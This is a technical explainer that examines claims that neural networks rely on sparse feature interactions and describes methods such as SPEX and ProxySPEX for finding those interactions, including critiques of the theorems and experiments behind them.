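A model with n features has 2ⁿ weights under either transform, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that most of them are small. A short list of them can be faithful only if the network happens to be nearly sparse. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that trained networks usually are, and by 2024 it had published more than 30 papers on the subject. All the theorems and experiments described here come from that group, so their design deserves scrutiny.

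### A theorem about average outputs

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on the number of large AND weights under three conditions. The quantity uₖ is the average output over all masks that keep exactly k features, minus the output with everything masked.

1. No interaction has an order above some limit M.
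2. The average output never falls as masks keep more features, so u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ.
3. The average output doesn't collapse when masks remove features. For some positive number p, uⱼ ≥ (j/k)ᵖ uₖ whenever j is less than k.

With p = 1, for example, masks that keep half the features must preserve at least half of the average effect. Ren and colleagues argue that the last two conditions are natural for a classifier, because objects in photographs are often partly hidden and a well-trained network should still recognise them, though with a little less confidence. Individual features can still lower the output, because the conditions apply only to averages.

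The proof deals with totals rather than single weights. Let Aⱼ be the sum of the weights of all groups of j features. A random mask that keeps k of the n features contains any given group of j with probability C(k, j)/C(n, j), so

uₖ = Σ [C(k, j) / C(n, j)] Aⱼ, summed over the orders j from 1 to M.

The averages therefore determine the totals, so a limit on the averages also limits the totals. By the third condition, no average can exceed nᵖ u₁. Ren and colleagues use this to show that each total is at most roughly n^(p+δ) u₁, where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

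The last step is to count. Let η be the size of the total Aⱼ divided by the sum of the absolute weights. It equals 1 if all the weights of that order have the same sign, and is close to 0 if they nearly cancel. The absolute weights then add up to |Aⱼ|/η, so the number of weights that reach a threshold τ is at most

|Aⱼ| / (τη).

For instance, if the pair weights total 2 and η is 0.25, the absolute weights add up to 8, so at most 80 pairs can have an absolute weight of 0.1 or more.

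Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. The second condition held for 85–90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. On average, 29 to 51 interactions per sentence had a weight above 5% of the largest weight. The theorem allowed 184 to 293, out of 1,024 possible groups of words. Sentences that failed the second condition had more interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024.

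### How much the conditions rule out

In this theorem, "sparse" means that the number of large weights grows polynomially with n. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates the limit as growing like n^ξ/τ and reports that ξ is usually between 1.9 and 2.2. The number of pairs grows like n²/2, so a limit of this kind allows every pair to matter. For example, a model with twenty inputs could add 1 for each input present and 1 for each pair present. It would meet all three conditions, with M = 2 and p = 2, and have 210 equally large terms.

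The conditions also depend heavily on M. M was nine in the experiment that compared the counts with the theorem's limit, which for ten words excludes only one group. An OR of nine of the ten features would then meet all three conditions, since its average output is 0.9 with one feature kept and 1 with two or more. But this OR has 511 AND terms, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The theorem still holds only because δ is large for this model, which the three conditions alone don't imply.

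The third condition excludes some dense models. The model that returns 1 when more than half of its twenty inputs are present has 431,910 AND terms. Its average output never falls as inputs are restored, but it stays at zero until eleven are present, which breaks the condition. The twenty-input alarm also breaks this condition, although it has only one AND term, so a network can be sparse without meeting all the conditions.

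### A version without a limit on order

In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou replaced the three conditions with two in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. The average output must rise as masks keep more features, and it must rise smoothly: the average gain from one more feature can't change by more than a constant divided by n from one step to the next. The new version has no maximum order and covers OR terms as well as AND terms. If the explanation has to match every masked output to within ε, the number of terms larger than ε is at most

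M / (ηε).

M now means the smallest sum of the order totals, ignoring their signs, that still fits the average outputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou have no formula for it, so they drew 10,000 random sequences of averages for each setting, computed M for each sequence, and reported the 95th percentile. The result therefore describes typical sequences and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

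They also measured η, which averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, and was above 0.1 for 97% and 87% of inputs respectively. If the full output is 1, M is 1 and ε is 0.02, the limit is 133 terms for an η of 0.376 and 500 terms for an η of 0.1.

Both versions depend on η more than on the conditions. Suppose a model has twenty features, and we add 0.1 to the weights of 95 pairs and subtract 0.1 from the weights of the other 95. The changes cancel within each mask size, so the averages stay the same and the model passes or fails the conditions as before. But it may have gained 190 interactions. Only η reflects the difference, and neither theorem predicts η. The 2026 measurements of η also used weights chosen to keep the sum of their absolute values small. That sum is the denominator of η, so the fitting method itself raises η.

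The case for sparsity therefore comes mostly from measurement. Zhang's group acknowledged some of the gaps in the proof in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that it is hard to check strictly whether a real network meets the 2023 conditions, and that the proof didn't cover AND and OR terms used together.

### Counting the terms

Zhang, Ren and Lou tested image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, language models on 100 sentences, and a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes on 100 motorbikes. The features were ten blocks of each image, ten hand-chosen words or phrases in each sentence, or nine parts of each motorbike. With so few features, they could run the networks on every possible mask. They measured the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct category or the predicted next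 word.

They then looked for the AND and OR weights with the smallest sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) that reproduced every masked output. Minimising this norm tends to push many weights to zero. Each reproduced output could be off by up to 2% of the average difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input.

On average, 10.2 to 79.1 of the roughly 2,000 candidate terms per input were large enough to count as salient, depending on the model. The number was fairly stable across language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. An explanation with the 100 largest terms and an adjusted constant had an R² of 0.997. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found about 22 salient terms per image of a handwritten digit and about 46 per small colour photograph.

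An R² of 0.997 is far higher than 100 terms would achieve by chance on 1,024 outputs. If the outputs were random numbers, the best 100 parity terms would reach only about 0.43. However, the result may reflect low order rather than sparsity. Ten features have only 55 single effects and pairs, and a regression on all 55 might also do well if the network responds smoothly to masking. The R² also combines the errors from all inputs, so inputs whose outputs vary a lot count for more, and the fit could be much worse for some of the others.

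### Do networks share their interactions?

If these interactions reflect the task and aren't just a product of the fit, different networks should share some of them. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) compared pairs of language models ranging from the older BERT-Large to Qwen3-8B. It used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, with ten words per prompt as features. Both models in a pair had to score the same next word. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

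Only 2 to 22 interactions per prompt were shared, and 58 to 78 were not. The shared ones were stronger, involved fewer words, and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. The positive and negative effects of the unshared ones largely cancelled out. Among the more advanced models, the shared interactions supplied 61–77% of the score, measured by comparing the net effects of the shared and unshared sets.

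A list of 2 to 22 terms might be short enough for people to read, but the percentage applies only to the full prompt, where all the terms are active. Masking a few words switches off some of the unshared terms, and the rest may no longer cancel. The percentage therefore doesn't show how well the shared terms alone would predict masked outputs. The design also favoured agreement between the models, because Lou and colleagues chose a next word that both ranked highly.

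Interactions also recur across inputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided photographs of people wearing glasses into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and listed the 100 most common salient interactions. On average, the list covered 83% of the salient interactions in a photograph. For motorbikes the figure was 69%. However, nine parts have only 81 interactions that involve one or two parts (9 single effects, 36 AND pairs and 36 OR pairs), so a list of 100 could include them all. If most salient interactions are of this kind, coverage could be high even when different photographs depend on different pairs.

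### Higher orders and overfitting

Separately trained networks are more likely to share low-order interactions than high-order ones. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a data set. More than 70% of the strength of the single-feature effects in one copy also appeared in the other, compared with about 33% for interactions of order six.

The orders of the interactions also change during training. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tracked this in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was in medium orders, probably in part because there are more possible groups of medium size (ten features form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one). In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions faded while low-order ones grew. In the second, interactions of higher and higher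 order appeared. The second phase began at about the time the gap between training and test error started to widen, a standard sign of overfitting, which means learning details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

Language models also lost many high-order interactions within the first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, according to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. The effects of these interactions had mostly cancelled each other out. The interactions that survived were mainly low-order, and in most cases more than half of them, weighted by strength, were shared with another model. With further fine-tuning, new high-order interactions emerged as the gap between training and test error grew.

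Ren and colleagues attribute the order in which networks learn interactions to noise, which affects high-order weights most. They model training as a regression in which noise gradually shrinks, so the network learns low-order interactions first and high-order ones later. Their predicted curves match the measured ones well. But they took the final weights from the trained network and chose the noise level at each stage to give the best match, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

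Noise could also explain why networks share few high-order interactions. Two networks might respond to masks in almost the same way and still have very different high-order weights, because small differences in output add up. The timing also doesn't prove that high-order interactions cause overfitting, because some rules have five or six conditions, and a network that has learned such a rule correctly will have a high-order interaction.

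### Where the authors expect sparsity to fail

In the 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues list five cases in which a network may have many non-zero AND weights:

- The outputs contain random noise, which spreads to every weight.
- The output depends only on how many features the mask keeps, for example +1 for an odd number and −1 for an even number.
- Any one of many features is enough, as when a single blue patch is enough to recognise the sky.
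- The output rises and falls periodically, like the sine of a sum.
- The task depends on every input, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones.

They suggest estimating and removing small noise, and treating a large OR as a single concept. The later studies include OR terms, which handle large ORs directly, and parity terms would do the same for parity rules.

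Ren and colleagues don't consider parity a typical classification task. This view is reasonable for recognising objects in photographs, where removing one patch leaves most of the evidence intact. It is less convincing for language models, which people also use for arithmetic and programming, where changing one digit can change the answer. The 2026 experiments on language models used ordinary sentences about topics such as economic policy and public health, so they provide little evidence about arithmetic or programming.

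### Does the method create the sparsity?

These experiments used only a few, carefully chosen features. In the 2026 image experiments, everything outside the ten chosen blocks stayed visible under every mask. Using whole phrases as features in text hid any interaction between words within a phrase. Lou and colleagues removed words with little meaning, such as articles and prepositions, then picked ten of the remaining words at random. They argue that a few words are often enough to study the general distribution of interactions, but this doesn't show that a whole prompt has only a few interactions.

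The fit itself also favours sparse explanations. With both AND and OR terms, there are about twice as many weights as outputs, so many sets of weights reproduce the network equally well, and the method picks one with a small L1 norm. For the invented scores of "never" and "fails", two fits tie:

| Term | AND terms only | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| "fails" | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
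| "never" AND "fails" | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| "never" OR "fails" | none | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

All three columns reproduce the four outputs exactly, but the effect of "never" on its own is zero in the first fit and positive in the second.

The same problem occurs with real networks. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, ran the fit twice on a BERT model that rates film reviews, starting from different initial values. Only 21% of the 100 largest terms of each kind appeared in both runs. The network and the input were the same, so the difference came from the method. A reader who saw only one list could easily mistake terms that depend on the starting values for facts about the network.

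Chen and colleagues' solution is to fit several networks together. For each group of features, the method mainly penalises the largest weight across the networks, so including a term in all of them increases the penalty little more than including it in one. This increased the overlap between networks. But because the agreement is partly a result of the method, it isn't independent evidence that the networks work alike.

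Lou and colleagues fitted each model separately, which avoids this circularity but brings back the ties. Their lists from different models overlapped by about a quarter at most, close to the 21% that Chen and colleagues found when they fitted one model twice. The settings differed, but some of the unshared interactions may well come from the fit rather than from differences between the models, and fitting the same model twice would show how many.

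AND terms alone don't have this problem, since the outputs determine their weights uniquely. The 2023 theorem and the counts of 29 to 51 are both about AND terms, so those counts are better evidence that the sparsity isn't just a product of the fit. But the counts depend on a threshold of 5% of the largest weight, so one very large weight can make many moderate ones look negligible.

Another difficulty is that masked inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. Ren and colleagues' comparison with partly hidden objects works for photographs, but a language model has probably never been trained on inputs in which a fixed vector replaces a word's internal representation, so its output may partly reflect the vector itself. The steady rise of the average output in 85–90% of sentences is somewhat reassuring, because it would be less likely if the masks simply disrupted the network.

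The choice of baseline can determine whether a model is sparse. Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs, all equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, it has a single AND term with a weight of 1. With a baseline of −1, all 1,024 weights, including the constant, are non-zero, and their absolute values range from 1 to 1,024. With a baseline of ½, every weight is 1/1,024.

Cheng and colleagues accept that the usual baselines can introduce bias, and refer to a method by their group that learns better ones. But as Ren and colleagues describe it, that method defines the best baseline by how sparse it makes the interactions. The resulting explanations may be clearer, but they can't show that the network depends on only a few interactions, because the baseline was chosen for sparsity.

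The baseline of ½ also shows how small terms can add up. A threshold of 2% of the output would discard all 1,024 weights, although they sum to the whole output. This didn't happen in the 2026 experiments, where an R² of 0.997 means the typical error from keeping only 100 terms was about 5% of the standard deviation of the outputs. But R² counts all 1,024 masks equally, and the full input is the only one where every dropped term is active at once.

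With twenty features, the same method would have about two million candidate terms, and experiments with ten features can't show whether the small terms would still cancel. Evidence for longer inputs has to come from methods that don't run the network on every masked version of the input, such as *SPEX*, which looks for a small number of parity terms.

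## How can coded masks find interactions without testing each one?

The most direct way to find a short list of interactions without running every mask is regression. An analyst runs the model on a sample of masks, treats every group of up to d features as a candidate, and looks for weights that reproduce the outputs. When there are more candidates than masks, many different sets of weights fit equally well. The LASSO, the type of regression behind LIME, chooses between them by penalising large weights. It minimises

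Σ (v(S) − v̂(S))² + λ Σ |F(T)|,

where the first sum runs over the masks in the sample and the second over the candidate groups. A larger λ sets more of the weights to exactly zero. In their *SPEX* experiments, Kang and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the weights on four-fifths of the masks and checking how well they predict the rest.

If only a few groups matter, the LASSO can find them with far fewer masks than candidates. But it still has to consider every candidate, and 100 features form 79 million groups of up to five. A table with a column for each group and a row for each of 30,000 masks would take about 300 gigabytes, even at one bit per entry. In the *SPEX* experiments, the indices that list every group could handle inputs of up to 63 features for second-order interactions, 31 for third-order and 15 for fourth-order. The usual limit of about 20 features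 is therefore a rule of thumb, and the actual limit depends on the order. Thies and colleagues report that KernelSHAP-IQ, another regression method, is accurate but needs an impractical number of masks to fit all the higher-order terms.

Kang and colleagues avoid testing each candidate interaction separately by choosing masks that measure huge numbers of them together. The masks follow a pattern that the researchers can use to identify which candidate produced the result.

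### Sorting the groups into bins

The analyst sets up a few switches, each controlling a random set of features, instead of tossing a coin for each feature. Turning on a switch reverses the state of every feature it controls, so masked features are restored and kept ones are masked. Suppose there are seven features, all masked at the start. Switch A controls features 1, 4 and 6, and switch B controls features 2, 4 and 7.

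| Switches on | Features kept |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| A | 1, 4, 6 |
| B | 2, 4, 7 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 6, 7 |

With both switches on, feature 4 changes state twice and ends up masked.

The parity term for feature 6 changes sign whenever A is on, and B has no effect on it. The parity term for the pair of features 4 and 7 behaves the same way, because A controls only one of the two features, while B controls both and its two sign changes cancel. The two terms are therefore identical on these four masks, so no computation can separate them using these masks alone.

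In general, a group's behaviour depends only on whether each switch controls an odd or an even number of its features. Two switches therefore sort the 128 groups, counting the empty one, into four bins of 32. The Fourier transform of the four outputs gives the total weight in each bin. For the bin that contains feature 6, the total is

¼ [v(none) − v(1, 4, 6) + v(2, 4, 7) − v(1, 2, 6, 7)].

Engineers call this merging "aliasing" and usually try to prevent it. Here it is useful because most weights are close to zero. If a bin has only one large weight, its total is nearly equal to that weight. The analyst then knows how strong the interaction is, but not which of the 32 groups it belongs to.

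### Reading a group's name from signs

To find out, the analyst repeats the four runs with a shift, meaning that some extra features are reversed in every mask. A shift leaves every term in the same bin but flips the sign of any term whose group contains an odd number of those features.

Suppose the bin's only large weight is 0.4 and belongs to a single feature. Three shifts are enough to identify which of the seven features it is. Each feature's number can be written with three binary digits, from 001 for feature 1 to 111 for feature 7. The first shift reverses the features whose first digit is 1, and the second and third shifts do the same for the second and third digits.

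| Extra features reversed | Bin total | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | +0.4 | |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | +0.4 | 0 |

The digits are 110, which is six in binary, so the weight belongs to feature 6. This took 16 queries, whereas a full transform would take 128. The difference grows quickly with the size of the input, because ten shifts are enough to identify one feature among 1,000.

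Three shifts aren't enough to identify a pair reliably. Features 2 and 4 together give the same signs as feature 6, 110, and fall in the same bin, so the analyst would report feature 6 instead of the pair. The analyst can sometimes catch such a mistake by checking the bin. Features 4 and 7 together give the signs 011, which is binary for 3, but neither switch controls feature 3. Feature 3 therefore belongs in a different bin, and the analyst can reject that answer. Identifying larger groups reliably takes more shifts and a better code.

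### Peeling

Two large weights sometimes share a bin. If they are 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 0.3, and a shift that flips only the second weight's sign changes the total to 0.7. If the bin held a single weight, a shift could change the total's sign but not its size, so the change in size shows that the bin contains more than one weight.

The analyst can then start again with new switches, which sort the groups differently. If the −0.2 is now alone in its bin, the analyst can identify it from its shifts and subtract it from the first bin. That leaves the 0.5 alone there, so it can be identified too. Each subtraction can isolate more weights, and the process, called peeling, continues until nothing new appears. Engineers already used peeling to decode messages sent over unreliable channels.

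### Group testing and the sparse Möbius transform

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues applied these ideas to AND terms, using masks that remove features instead of reversing them. An AND term disappears when a mask removes any feature in its group. This makes the search similar to group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 to screen soldiers for syphilis. Doctors would mix blood from many soldiers and test the mixture, and a negative result would clear all of them at once.

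In the search for interactions, the features in an important group correspond to the infected soldiers, and the set of removed features is the pool. If a bin contains one AND term, a total that drops to zero means the pool included at least one feature from that term's group, and an unchanged total means it included none. The bin a term falls into likewise depends on which switches control at least one of its features.

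Kang and colleagues illustrate the method with the review "Her acting never fails to impress", keeping only its four largest AND weights. They sort the groups into four bins in two different ways. Two of the weights share a bin in one sorting, but one of them is alone in the other, so peeling separates them. If the groups may be of any size, identifying them requires removing each of the six words in turn. That brings the total to 56 queries, compared with 64 for running every mask. The reduction is small for six words but much larger for a hundred, because for a fixed number of terms the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of words.

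Their two main theorems cover a model with K non-zero AND weights and no noise. If the groups are drawn at random from all possible groups, the number of queries grows like K·n. If no group has more than t features, it grows like K·t·log n, provided t grows slowly enough with n. In both cases, the probability that the method succeeds approaches 1 as the problem grows. The first theorem has limited practical interest because such random groups each contain about half of the features. The second is closer to real models, but it still assumes that the important groups are unrelated to each other. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that words in a strong pair probably also appear together in important triples, and they expect a better algorithm could exploit this.

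The method also worked on some real models with small inputs. For a model that diagnoses breast cancer and another that rates film reviews, its explanations were up to twice as faithful as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms. On a reading test with sentences as features, it did little better than the best explanation with one score per sentence. Kang and colleagues think this is because a single sentence usually contained the answer.

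They also extended the second theorem to noisy measurements, but they added the noise directly to the bin totals. In a real network, the noise is in the outputs, and the Möbius transform amplifies it before it reaches the totals. The theorem doesn't account for this amplification, which made the method fail in practice.

### How SPEX works

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) uses eight random switches, which give 256 masks and 256 bins. It does this three times with different switches, so every group belongs to three bins. The shifts come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code.

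Such a code adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. For a text of 1,000 words, SPEX gives the decoder 1,000 zeros, one for each word, followed by 55 check digits. These digits are the signs read from a bin, with 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip. They don't match a message of all zeros, so the decoder looks for the closest valid message, which has a 1 for every word in the interaction. The decoder's corrections therefore mark the words we want to find. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard algebraic procedure, finds them without trying the groups one by one.

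The code can correct up to t errors, and SPEX sets t to 5. Each feature in the group counts as an error, and so does each misread sign. The code can therefore still identify an interaction of three features when two signs are misread, but an interaction of five features leaves no room for misread signs. Identifying a group of up to five among 1,000 features takes at least 43 bits, so a code with 55 check digits is fairly close to the minimum.

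Signs are easiest to misread when the bin total is close to zero. The decoder therefore also tries several versions of the message with the most doubtful signs changed, and takes the most likely version that it can decode. It then checks that the group belongs in the bin it came from, which would be true of a randomly chosen wrong group only once in 256 times, and that the measured totals closely match the group's pattern of signs. If the group passes both checks, SPEX estimates its weight by averaging the bin's totals with the flips undone. It subtracts this weight from the group's bins in all three sortings and tries the remaining bins again. Kang and colleagues describe this process as message passing between bins and interactions.

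Each mask is run once without a shift and once for each of the 55 shifts, so an input of 1,000 features takes

3 × 256 × (55 + 1) = 43,008 queries.

100 features require 31,488 queries, so ten times as many features require only about 37% more. The masks don't depend on earlier outputs, so all the queries can run at the same time.

A rough calculation shows why three sortings might be enough. In film reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX found 82 terms on average. If 82 terms fall into 256 bins at random, each has a 73% chance of being alone in its bin in any one sorting, and a 98% chance of being alone in at least one of the three. Peeling can recover some of the terms that are never alone.

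Small terms are a bigger problem, because every bin contains a huge number of them. The terms that SPEX found in those reviews left 29% of the variance unexplained. Spread over 256 bins, this variance adds an error of about √(0.29/256), or 3% of the output's standard deviation, to each total. If a term were much weaker than that, SPEX would misread many of its signs.

Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work, so the case for it depends on how it performs in experiments. They chose three sortings based on results for a simpler problem, and set t to 5 because most of the interactions involved fewer than five features. They also report that an earlier algorithm of this kind, published by Li and colleagues in 2014, failed on every problem in the SPEX paper.

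### Faithfulness on reviews and questions

The experiments used three data sets. *Sentiment* consisted of 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, which a fine-tuned DistilBERT model rated as positive or negative. *HotpotQA* asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were the sentences of those articles. *DROP* asks questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, and the features were its words. Kang and colleagues gave 100 examples from each of the last two data sets to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They replaced masked words with a placeholder for an unknown word and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer.

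They compared SPEX with LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, which give one score per feature, and with Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor, which score every group of features up to a chosen size. They gave each method the same number of masks. The table shows the average R² for some of the lengths.

| Input | Terms found by SPEX | SPEX | Best with one score per feature | Best interaction index |
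|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentiment*, 16–31 words | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| *Sentiment*, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| *Sentiment*, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| *DROP*, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| *DROP*, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| *HotpotQA*, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| *HotpotQA*, 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
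| *HotpotQA*, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

For short inputs, SPEX was about as faithful as the best interaction index. A LASSO over parity terms might have been more faithful than either. Kang and colleagues say that this LASSO is usually more faithful than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, and that a refined SPEX would probably use it whenever the input is short enough.

For longer inputs, the only competitors were methods that give each feature one score. SPEX beat the best of them in every group, by 0.04 to 0.24. SHAP did much worse than LIME and Banzhaf values, with an R² of −17 for the longest reviews, but the comparison isn't fair because SHAP scores aren't designed to predict masked outputs. SPEX's advantage over LIME and Banzhaf values is good evidence that interactions matter in long texts and that SPEX can find some of them.

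These results are less encouraging about sparsity itself. With ten hand-picked features, Zhang, Ren and Lou reached an R² of 0.997 using 100 terms, whereas SPEX's lists for the longest inputs had an R² of 0.55 to 0.71. SPEX may have missed many terms in long texts, but this doesn't explain why it reached only 0.87 for the shortest *HotpotQA* inputs, which had 8 to 15 sentences. For up to 14 sentences, SPEX's design calls for more masks than exist, so an analyst could run them all and calculate every weight exactly. Some of the variation in this group probably comes from terms that are too small, too numerous or of too high an order for SPEX to decode.

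The number of terms also fell as the reviews got longer, from 370 for the shortest to 82 for the longest. R² fell too, so the drop doesn't show that DistilBERT uses fewer interactions in long reviews. Kang and colleagues also report the terms as a share of all possible groups, which for long inputs is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent. We learn little about the model from that figure, because any list short enough to print would be a tiny share of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups.

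### Removing features and finding the right sentences

Kang and colleagues also ran a test that starts from the full input instead of random masks. They used each method to predict which r features would change the output most when removed, then removed those features and measured the actual change. On inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as second-order indices for *Sentiment* and better than every other method for *DROP* and *HotpotQA*. On longer inputs, it did better than the methods that give one score per feature.

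That advantage depends on having enough masks. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues repeated the removal test with only 8n log₂ n masks, or about 3,000 to 7,000 for inputs of 64 to 128 sentences. With that many masks, SPEX beat a LASSO with one score per feature on *Sentiment*, but not on *HotpotQA*, *DROP* or a set of captioned images.

*HotpotQA* also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. For each method, Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions, calculated the share of labelled sentences in each, and averaged the ten shares. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of masks, and it needed relatively few masks to come close to its best score. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

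The average score is weaker evidence about interactions than that example. A term with only one labelled sentence gets full marks, so a method can score well by finding the right sentences without finding how they combine. Sanchez and Bin Yu, who is also an author of *SPEX*, point out in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) that the human labels are a flat set, so they can't confirm the structure of the interactions. The labels also show what people need to answer the question, which may not be what the model used. If a model answered from the wrong sentences, a faithful explanation should score badly.

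### Two models and one trolley problem

GPT-4o mini nearly always got the altered trolley problem wrong. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. The model has to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. Kang and colleagues used the log probability of "true" minus that of "false" as the value function. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". They think this is a sign that GPT-4o mini may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

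Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly, answering correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs, but apparently for different reasons. SPEX gave negative weights to many single words in the sentence about stretching, and it found a third-order interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". When Kang and colleagues deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The improvement is surprising, because the risk of strain is a reason not to pull the lever, so mentioning it should have made the right answer easier. But the model was still wrong nearly 80% of the time, so the sentence can explain only a small part of the failure. SHAP also gave its most negative scores to "pulling" and "lever", both in the deleted sentence, so the test doesn't show that the interactions were needed to find the problem.

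The same method works on images. Kang and colleagues divided a photograph into 48 patches and asked a vision-language model what the photograph showed. The model answered that a dog was playing with a basketball. Patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches showing the ball. Patches showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, which suggests that they were partly redundant.

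### Where SPEX fails

SPEX can fail when a model isn't sparse, even if all its interactions are of low order. Suppose a model has 100 features and gives the same parity weight to all 4,950 pairs. Each of the 256 bins would contain about 19 pairs. Almost no pair would be alone in its bin, so peeling couldn't start. Adding switches would help, but each one doubles the number of queries.

Interactions among many features cause a separate problem. An alarm that needs all ten of its inputs has 1,024 tiny parity terms, and more than a third of them involve more than five features, which the code isn't guaranteed to decode. SPEX would probably miss this interaction entirely.

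The lists are also hard for people to use. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow and that the results need better visualisation. Even the shortest average list in their experiments had 36 terms, and converting the parity weights to AND terms can make a list longer. Sanchez and Yu write that complex interactions between words or phrases are still hard even for researchers to interpret. On their five-level scale for interpretation methods, they give SPEX partial credit on three levels. They give it none for showing that different users would understand the results in the same way, or for leading to a new finding that an experiment confirmed. This was a brief assessment of SPEX on *HotpotQA*, not a study of users. It didn't consider the trolley problem, where the interaction led to a successful change in the prompt.

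The other main obstacle is the number of queries. At one query per second, the 43,008 queries needed to explain a single input take about twelve hours. Using four switches instead of eight reduces the number to 2,688, but leaves only 16 bins in each sorting. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX with four switches still often beat methods that give each feature one score. But in *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues found that SPEX matched the LASSO's faithfulness only near the largest number of masks they tried. Their own method is about as faithful as SPEX but needs roughly a tenth of the queries.

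## How can a simpler model reveal the interactions?

An analyst can reduce the computation by fitting a simpler model, called a proxy, to the network's outputs on randomly masked inputs and then calculating the interactions from the proxy. The analyst runs the network only to produce the proxy's training data. The interactions are exact for the proxy, but they describe the network only as well as the proxy imitates it.

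### From a tree to a list of interactions

The usual proxy is a sum of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests of whether the mask keeps a particular feature, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a predicted output.

To grow a tree for the toy pair, the algorithm tries each feature as the first split and picks the one that reduces the squared error most. Splitting on "never" removes 17% of the variance and splitting on "fails" removes only 3%, so the tree starts with "never". It then splits both branches on "fails", and the error drops to zero. This procedure is greedy, meaning that it chooses each split for the immediate reduction in error, without revising earlier ones.

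The finished tree has four paths, and each one translates into AND weights:

| Path | Output | "never" | "fails" | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" kept, "fails" masked | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| "never" masked, "fails" kept | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| both kept | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | | −0.4 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The second path contributes −0.4 when the mask keeps "never" but not "fails". We can represent this with a weight of −0.4 for "never" and a weight of +0.4 for the pair, which cancels the first when both words are present. A single path therefore yields both a main effect and an interaction. Features interact only if they share a path, so a tree with at most three splits on any path has no interactions above order three.

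One tree is rarely enough to imitate a network. Gradient boosting fits a small tree, scales down its predictions, fits another tree to the remaining errors, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Each weight in the combined model is the sum of the corresponding weights in the scaled trees, so the analyst can convert each tree separately and add up the results.

Boosted trees need only one column per feature, whereas the LASSO needs one for every candidate group. With 100 features, a tree compares at most 100 options for each split.

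### ProxySPEX step by step

ProxySPEX, the method that Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, has four steps:

1. Draw random masks, with a coin toss for each feature, and run the network on them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs, using cross-validation to choose the settings. The options include 500 to 5,000 trees, with at most three questions in a row, at most five, or no limit.
3. Convert the trees to parity weights and keep only the largest.
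4. Optionally, refit those weights to the network's outputs by regression, and use the new weights if they lower the cross-validation error.

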